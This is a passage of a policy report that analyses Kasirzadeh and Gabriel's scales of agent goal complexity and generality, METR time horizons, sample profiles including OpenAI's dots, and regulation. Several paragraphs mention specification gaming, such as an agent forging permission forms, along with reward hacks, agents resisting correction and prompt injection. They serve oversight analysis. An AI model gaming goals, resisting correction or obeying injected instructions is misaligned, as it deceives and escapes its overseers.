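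The time horizon captures something important about goal complexity because METR counts only coherent tasks that nobody could easily split among many workers. It would treat a thousand one-hour math problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. An agent that can do this manages interdependent steps, much as GC.4 requires.

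Task length does not capture every part of goal complexity. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including limited resources, novelty and a changing environment. These resemble the constraints and shifting goals that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count as complexity. Models did worse on messier tasks even when the tasks took humans the same amount of time, so two eight-hour tasks can differ considerably in how hard they are for a model.

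Human time also depends on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Time horizons vary even more by domain. In its note on the measure's limits, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. An agent therefore has many time horizons, but its agentic profile includes only one goal-complexity rating.

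Horizons would also be hard to turn into GC levels because cut-offs at equal multiples of human time would not mark equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

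The largest gap is at GC.5. METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they can't test how an agent would interpret a vague objective or what it would pursue without a given goal. Some newer tasks come closer. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR still chose the goal, but the task requires judgment about what is worth measuring. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, though in a year the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

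### Complexity classes and the game of Go

In footnotes to the scale, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link goal complexity to complexity classes from computer science. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains those whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel associate GC.1 with P, GC.3 and GC.4 with NP, and GC.5 with problems beyond the usual classes, such as undecidable ones. They give no class for GC.2.

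These matches don't work, mainly because P and NP classify families of problems whose inputs can grow without limit, such as whether a delivery van can visit n towns within a given distance. An agent's goal is nearly always a single case, or a range of cases of limited size. If the goal is to deliver six particular parcels today, for example, a computer can simply try all 720 orders.

Even as a loose analogy, the complexity classes don't separate the levels. GC.3 and GC.4 share a class, and every problem in P is also in NP, so a goal in NP could still be GC.1. Linear programming, which companies use to balance production, storage and transport across supply chains, is in P, although managing a supply chain sounds like GC.4. Sudoku on boards of any size is among the hardest problems in NP, yet filling in the grid is a single goal. The analogy links GC.5 to undecidable problems. No algorithm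 can solve every case of an undecidable problem, so neither can an AI agent, which runs on algorithms.

Go is another counterexample. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that determining the winner from a given position on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete under the basic ko rule, which forbids immediately recreating the previous position. Generalized Go is therefore among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. It is provably outside P, and computer scientists widely believe that it is outside NP too. Its exact complexity class is unknown under rules that forbid repeating any earlier position. It is still PSPACE-hard under those rules, as David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved in 1980, which would also put it outside NP if the usual conjectures hold.

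The footnotes imply that AlphaGo should rank above GC.4, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it GC.2. However, AlphaGo never solved generalized Go. It plays very well, though not perfectly, on one board size. The result is a reason to drop the footnotes, but it has little bearing on AlphaGo's rating.

### The six levels of generality

Generality may be a doubtful requirement for being an agent, but it is useful for telling agents apart.

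| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.0, null | Can perform no task in any domain |
| G.1, single specialty | Masters one task, such as one game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related domains |
| G.2, one task domain | Masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3, multiple task domains | Works successfully in domains that need different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creativity |
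| G.4, most task domains | Works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5, fully general | Can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks |

The theoretical limit of generality is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described mathematically. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. This calculation is uncomputable, meaning that no computer could carry it out.

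For a more practical model, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw on *Levels of AGI* (2024), in which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade progress toward artificial general intelligence. Morris and colleagues classify systems only as narrow or general, but they also grade each system's performance against that of skilled adults. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo is their example of a narrow Virtuoso.

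Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, divide breadth into six levels and drop the performance grades, describing performance only with words such as "mastery" and "successfully". They don't say how often an agent must succeed at a task for its domain to count. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both G.3, a rating that doesn't show how much more often one of them gets things right.

### The missing reliability rating

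No other scale makes up for this loss, so two agents can have the same profile even if one fails far more often. Suppose two payroll agents each need 20 correct steps to pay a company's staff, and their errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the payroll without error in about 82% of months, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so in only about 36%. The company would need to supervise the weaker agent much more closely, but the profile would not show this.

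Restoring the performance grades would only partly solve the problem. An agent can outperform most professionals on average and still make rare, disastrous mistakes. An average also doesn't show which tasks the agent fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks belonged to each group could rely on it for some of them without much checking.

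Good reliability ratings would take a lot of work. METR says that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before automating them is worthwhile, but that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. An easier improvement would be to attach a success rate to the existing ratings, since "GC.4 at 80% on accounting tasks" is more useful to an overseer than "GC.4".

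### How the two scales come apart

Goal complexity and generality often rise together, since a better foundation model tends to improve both, but the *Nature* article treats them as analytically independent. 凤凰网 reports the article's two examples, a system that manages global air traffic and a simple household assistant. The air-traffic system has extremely complex goals because it must keep aircraft apart while handling weather, delays and crowded runways, but it works in a single field. The household assistant does only basic tasks, but in many parts of daily life.

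The air-traffic system would probably be GC.4 and G.2. The household assistant is clearly GC.1, but its generality is harder to rate. Setting a timer, dimming the lights and adding milk to a shopping list belong to different parts of life, but they need much the same cognitive abilities, and G.3 requires tasks that need different ones. The upper levels also cover only cognitive tasks, so it is unclear how much learning to cook, clean and fold laundry should raise a robot's rating.

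Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also blur the distinction in the 2025 preprint, where they write that more general agents can set and pursue their own objectives across domains. Setting one's own goals defines GC.5, but a general agent need not do this. A translation and research assistant, for example, may cover dozens of fields and never act without a request.

### What the two ratings imply for oversight

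The main worry about goal complexity is that people may be unable to tell whether an agent is still doing what they wanted. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think simple tests can be enough at GC.1. For example, an assessor can compare a summarization agent's output with summaries written by people. When goals involve long-term plans or trade-offs between values, even an expert may struggle to judge the result. For such goals, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they can't fully check themselves, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings.

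According to 凤凰网, the *Nature* article adds that complex goals can lead to specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of a goal but misses its purpose. An agent told to get every permission form back before a school trip might forge the missing ones. The article calls for continuous auditing, a unique identifier for each action and standard protocols for communication between agents. These measures would help an investigator trace the forged forms to the agent, but they would not prevent the forgery. An auditor would notice it only if they knew that the school wanted the parents' consent, not just completed forms.

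However, specification gaming does not require very complex goals. METR's tasks are well specified, but it still checks its test runs for "reward hacks", in which a model earns the score without properly doing the task. It also found that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. A low rating for goal complexity is therefore a weak reason to test only an agent's outputs, especially if the agent can influence how people score it.

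An agent's generality affects who should regulate it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect specialized agents to cause problems mostly within their own field, where sector rules are usually enough. General-purpose agents can carry risks from one field to another or behave unexpectedly when used in ways nobody planned for. 凤凰网 reports that a single agent could affect health care, finance, education and the labor market, and that the *Nature* article favors a centralized framework to coordinate oversight across these sectors.

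The air-traffic system shows the limits of this rule. It does one kind of work, but its failure could strand passengers, delay medical supplies and halt factories waiting for parts. Aviation regulators could set rules for the system itself, while other sectors would still need plans for an outage. Generality measures how many kinds of work an agent does, which can differ greatly from how many sectors depend on it.

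Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also link generality to jobs, since an agent that can do more kinds of work could displace a larger share of workers. Breadth alone is unlikely to do that, as the household assistant shows, and they accept that goal complexity also matters. Reliability and context matter too. METR warns that even an AI with an eight-hour time horizon could not automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score, and because METR's test tasks are more like work for a newcomer than for an experienced employee.

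## Agentic profiles and their use in regulation

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the four ratings into agentic profiles for four example systems, which the *Nature* article also uses, according to 凤凰网.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3: chooses its moves alone, but people start and end games and handle technical problems | E.1: acts only inside a simulated game and can't change the rules | GC.2: pursues one goal, winning, through a complex sequence of moves | G.1: plays only Go |
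| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | A.2: writes its responses alone, but people start each task and check the output | E.2: influences people's decisions but can't act online | GC.3: responds sensibly to a range of complicated requests | G.3: handles tasks in several domains, such as advice and translation |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision | E.3: acts mainly through people but can also operate software | GC.4: coordinates several objectives over longer sequences | G.3: combines language, computer use and analysis across domains |
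| Waymo's car | A.4: drives without human control, though it may ask remote staff for help in unusual cases | E.4: acts directly on the physical world, with effects that are hard or impossible to reverse | GC.4: balances safety, speed and comfort while planning routes and avoiding obstacles | G.2: handles the set of tasks that driving requires |

### Why profiles don't produce a ranking

One agent clearly ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. By that test, Claude ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo's car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three of the six possible pairs have no order:

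- **AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5:** AlphaGo has more autonomy, while ChatGPT-3.5 is higher on the other three scales.
- **ChatGPT-3.5 and Waymo's car:** ChatGPT-3.5 is more general, while the car is higher on the other three.
- **Claude and Waymo's car:** Claude is more general, the car has more autonomy and efficacy, and they tie on goal complexity.

Adding up the ratings would rank the systems, with totals of 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude and 14 for the car. But the totals hide differences that matter for oversight. Claude and the car are one point apart, although only the car can hit a pedestrian. An unsupervised agent in a simulation, rated A.5, E.1, GC.4 and G.3, would have the same total as Claude. Adding also lets a low rating offset a high one, even though a car's inability to do unrelated tasks, such as translation, doesn't make it safer.

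According to 凤凰网, the framework's central lesson for governance is that a more capable agent doesn't always need more governance, because different capabilities call for different measures.

### Ratings that could have been different

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo E.1 but also credit it with "complete mastery" of its domain. AlphaGo beats the best human players, so it has a great deal of control over who wins. If that counts as comprehensive impact, AlphaGo is E.3, the same as Claude. The correct rating depends on whether controlling an environment means controlling its results or its rules. The choice makes little practical difference, since a simulated Go board is harmless either way.

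Claude's E.3 rating matters more. It could mean intermediate impact in a mediated environment or constrained impact in a physical one, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say which they chose. They mention API calls, which let one program operate another, as a more direct way for Claude to affect the world. The scale has no category for direct digital action, so a rater would choose E.2, the level of ChatGPT-3.5, if they considered these effects mediated and minor, or E.4, the level of Waymo's car, if they considered them lasting and equivalent to physical action.

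Two other ratings fit their definitions poorly. ChatGPT-3.5 is rated GC.3, which requires an agent to break a complex goal into subgoals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are complex enough, so GC.2 might be more accurate. AlphaGo's autonomy looks closer to A.4 than A.3, since it chooses every move during a game and needs people only before or after the game, or when something goes wrong. With an A.4 rating, AlphaGo would have more autonomy than Claude, and a fourth pair would become impossible to rank.

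Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the ratings themselves and report no test of whether independent raters would agree. Such a test would give several assessors the same documents and compare their ratings. It would also need to correct for chance, because agents on the market may cluster at a few levels. Suppose two raters each give 80% of products G.3 and the rest G.2. They would agree on 68% of products even if they assigned the ratings at random (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agreed on 75%, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, would be only about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement:

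κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22

According to 凤凰网, the question of whether the scales have the right number of levels also still needs validation.

### A profile of OpenAI's dots

All four published examples are old by late 2026. A more current product is the "dot", a personal agent that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe it as always on, running on the GPT-6 Astra model, with its own cloud computer. The user gives it a goal, connects apps and defines what it may do on its own. Users can also pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot*.

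According to OpenAI's launch post, quoted in Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026), a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When its user isn't working with it, the dot reads the connected apps with read-only tools and looks for ways to help. One early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it once he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a similar example, in which a dot notices that a television its user bought has dropped in price and requests a refund after the user agrees.

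The ratings below are this report's own estimates, not OpenAI's or Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. They apply the 2025 scales to OpenAI's descriptions and assume a user who wants to approve consequential steps.

| Scale | Estimate | Reason | Where raters could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | Makes progress between conversations but asks before steps such as sending an invoice | A.4 if the user lets it take those steps alone |
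| Efficacy | E.3 | Can make lasting changes, such as sending documents and rewriting an app; the estimate treats these as mediated | E.4 if direct software actions count as physical |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | Can plan, write and test a change to an app, or investigate new data and update a presentation | GC.5 if looking for unrequested ways to help counts as generating its own goals |
| Generality | G.3 | Handles writing, coding, research and planning | G.4 if tests showed success in most human cognitive domains |

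The generality estimate is based partly on the tasks that OpenAI advertises. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists these as scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems. They are varied but mostly office work.

These estimates give a dot the same profile as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 system, although a dot works around the clock and has access to far more software. If it received the higher rating on every scale, it would match or exceed Waymo's car on all four. The same public descriptions support very different profiles, and a regulator would need OpenAI's test results and permission settings to choose between them.

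Dots also complicate the idea of one profile per deployment. Each user decides what a dot may do on its own, so two dots on the same model could differ by a level or more in autonomy and efficacy. OpenAI could hardly assess every user's settings separately, but it could publish a profile for the most permissive settings it allows. That profile would overstate the risk for cautious users but would still cover the riskiest dots.

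### When an agent needs a new profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe profiles as dynamic because developers can change an agent substantially without replacing its base model. Access to outside knowledge can raise goal complexity by letting an agent update its understanding of the world, and memory can raise it by letting the agent continue a plan over time. Better reasoning can raise both goal complexity and autonomy by helping the agent get around obstacles without human guidance.

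Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when an altered agent becomes a different agent and needs a new profile. They say the same question arises in software and model licensing. They don't settle it, but they favor regularly reappraising each deployment.

A fixed reassessment schedule would work badly for a product like dots. On 28 October, 29 days after the launch, OpenAI began letting dots send unprompted text messages to some users in the United States. On 2 December it extended dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. An annual review could miss both changes. Reassessing dots after every update would be excessive, since OpenAI's release notes list more than 30 product changes between 21 September and 30 October, most of them unrelated to dots. Even the texting feature probably leaves the ratings unchanged, because a dot can text only its own user.

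A more practical approach is to reassess an agent after certain kinds of change. Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe something similar for agents' digital credentials in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They ask model developers to announce material changes, such as further training or a capability upgrade, and the organizations that deploy an agent to certify its identity again. Similarly, a new model, a powerful new tool or broader permissions could trigger a new profile.

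Memory is harder to handle because it can change an agent's behavior without an update. Casper and Mindermann cite work from Shanghai AI Lab showing that an agent that improves through experience can become less safe after particular incidents enter its memory. They recommend monitoring the agent without relying on its own reports, and saving copies of its memory so operators can undo harmful changes. Such monitoring would also help a regulator notice when a profile is out of date.

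### What profiles add to risk tiers and sector rules

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the EU's AI Act and the NIST framework as tiered oversight that matches safeguards to risk. This is accurate for the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and places strict duties on a list of high-risk ones, but less accurate for the NIST framework. According to *Governance & Regulation*, part of an online survey of language-model agents, the NIST framework is voluntary and organizes risk management around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It gives organizations a process to follow and doesn't assign systems to tiers.

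A profile can distinguish between agents in the same risk tier. Under the AI Act, software that screens job applicants is generally high-risk because of its purpose. One system might only rank applications for a recruiter, while another rejects people and books interviews by itself. The second has more autonomy and efficacy, and its errors reach applicants before anyone can correct them. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, but Article 14 requires human oversight that suits a system's level of autonomy. It provides no scale for this, so the framework's autonomy levels, A.0 to A.5, could help.

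Annex XIII of the AI Act also lists what the European Commission should consider when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The criteria include the model's autonomy, the tools it can access, how many tasks it can do and how many registered users it has. The first three resemble the framework's autonomy, efficacy and generality, though the Act does not grade them.

Two frameworks from official bodies in Asia overlap with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, but neither uses the same set. Casper and Mindermann report that a framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, bases safety classification on how critical the setting is, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is deployed. A framework from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, groups agents' capabilities into cognitive, interaction and operational categories.

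Sector rules can reflect knowledge of the people an agent affects, which no profile contains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that classroom assistants, for example, may need stronger safeguards because they deal with children. A homework tutor for children and one for adults could have identical profiles. However, sector rules are harder to apply to an agent that may reschedule a meeting, rewrite software and chase a refund on the same day. A single profile can describe that agent to the authorities in every sector where it works.

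### What profiles leave out

An agentic profile doesn't include the user's intent. One person might ask an agent to watch for new apartment listings, and another might ask it to watch an ex-partner's social media posts. The agent's abilities are the same in both cases, so its profile is too. The AI Act does somewhat better because it considers a system's intended purpose, but users can still choose a purpose other than the one the developer stated.

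Profiles also omit the number of copies in operation. The TC260 framework takes this number into account, and Annex XIII does so through user numbers. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users will soon be able to control several dots. Ten dots with the same profile could send ten times as many messages as one. Agents that share a model may also share its mistakes, so one misleading web page could cause thousands of them to make the same error at once.

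Interaction between agents creates a further problem. Casper and Mindermann cite researchers who argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, even without an attacker. When Microsoft tested many agents together, it found risks that appear only in networks, such as false information that grows as agents repeat it and attacks that pass unnoticed through a chain of agents. Rating each agent separately would miss these risks. It may also be unclear what to rate. Since 16 October, GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT has been able to split a task among several agents. An assessor could profile each agent or treat the whole team as one, and the team would probably have higher goal complexity than its individual agents.

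*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) grades preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Independent operation resembles autonomy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework, but their scales don't measure the other two, which concern how firmly an agent holds to its preferences and goals. An agent that readily accepts correction and one that resists it could therefore have the same profile. The paper proposes to measure and control these properties through the model's internal representations, and to use the measurements to set domain-specific limits, insurance prices and overall ceilings on agency. That would give regulators firmer thresholds, provided the internal measurements predict how an agent behaves in use.

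### How the Singapore Consensus uses the framework

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus cites the 2025 preprint when discussing when an agent is ready for release. It says that as autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality increase, verification becomes harder and agents need more human oversight. This simplifies the preprint considerably, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link verification mainly to goal complexity and use generality to decide whether rules should cover one sector or several. Separate ratings are much less useful if all four are treated only as reasons for more oversight.

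The companion report's own recommendations take the form of ten principles:

- **Design:** least privilege (an agent has only the access its current task requires), traceable identity and auditability.
- **Testing and release:** validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability.
- **Operation:** runtime assurance (checking that an agent still behaves as it did when approved), interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

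A profile helps developers and deployers decide how extensively to apply the principles to a particular agent. For example, an A.4 agent has a greater need for a stop mechanism that it can't disable, and an E.4 agent has a greater need for a way to reverse its actions. Least privilege can also change the profile, since removing an agent's access to email reduces what it can affect.

None of the four scales measures adversarial resilience, which is how well an agent withstands attacks such as prompt injection. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in a web page or message take over the agent. Two agents with the same profile could differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to such attacks.

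Human oversight can also weaken while an agent's profile stays the same. Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic and Perplexity have warned US officials about approval fatigue, in which users grow accustomed to confirmation requests and stop reading them. Anthropic's data on real use are somewhat more encouraging, since experienced users more often approve actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

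### Accountability and who sets the levels

According to 凤凰网, the *Nature* article argues that agents with high efficacy in physical environments need clearer chains of responsibility and better records than agents in simulations. The article's proposed action identifiers would help more here than identifiers for agents alone. In a comment that Casper and Mindermann quote, OpenAI told US officials that an incident may result from the order and combination of an agent's tool calls. A numbered record of the agent's actions would show that order, even though the agent's identity alone would not.

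Suppose a dot sends a customer an invoice for $9,000 instead of $900. Action identifiers could link the email to the dot's calculation, the file it used and the user's approval. They could show whether the error came from the accounting app or the model, and whether the approval request displayed the amount. They would not determine who has to pay for the mistake. According to 凤凰网, the *Nature* article leaves open how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, integrators and platform owners, and how profiles relate to liability for harm, fiduciary duties and duties of supervision.

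The Singapore companion report offers a partial answer by assigning duties. Developers build the test environments, logs and stop mechanisms. Deployers decide how much autonomy to allow and when to restrict it. Cloud platforms provide isolated places for agents to run, and third-party evaluators check that an agent meets the criteria for release. This division works best when separate organizations fill the roles, but with dots, OpenAI supplies the model, the agent and the cloud computer, while the user or an employer sets many of the permissions.

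The *Nature* article reportedly also leaves open who should define the levels and assign the ratings. Developers know the most about their agents but benefit from low ratings. If E.4 brought stricter duties than E.3, OpenAI would have a reason to classify a dot's software actions as mediated. It would therefore be better for a regulator or standards body to define the levels and for independent evaluators to assign the ratings, using evidence that developers and deployers must provide. The evaluators would need access to permissions and logs that companies usually keep private. This access would be hardest to arrange for interacting agents from rival companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation has warned that commercial secrecy can obstruct joint testing in such cases.
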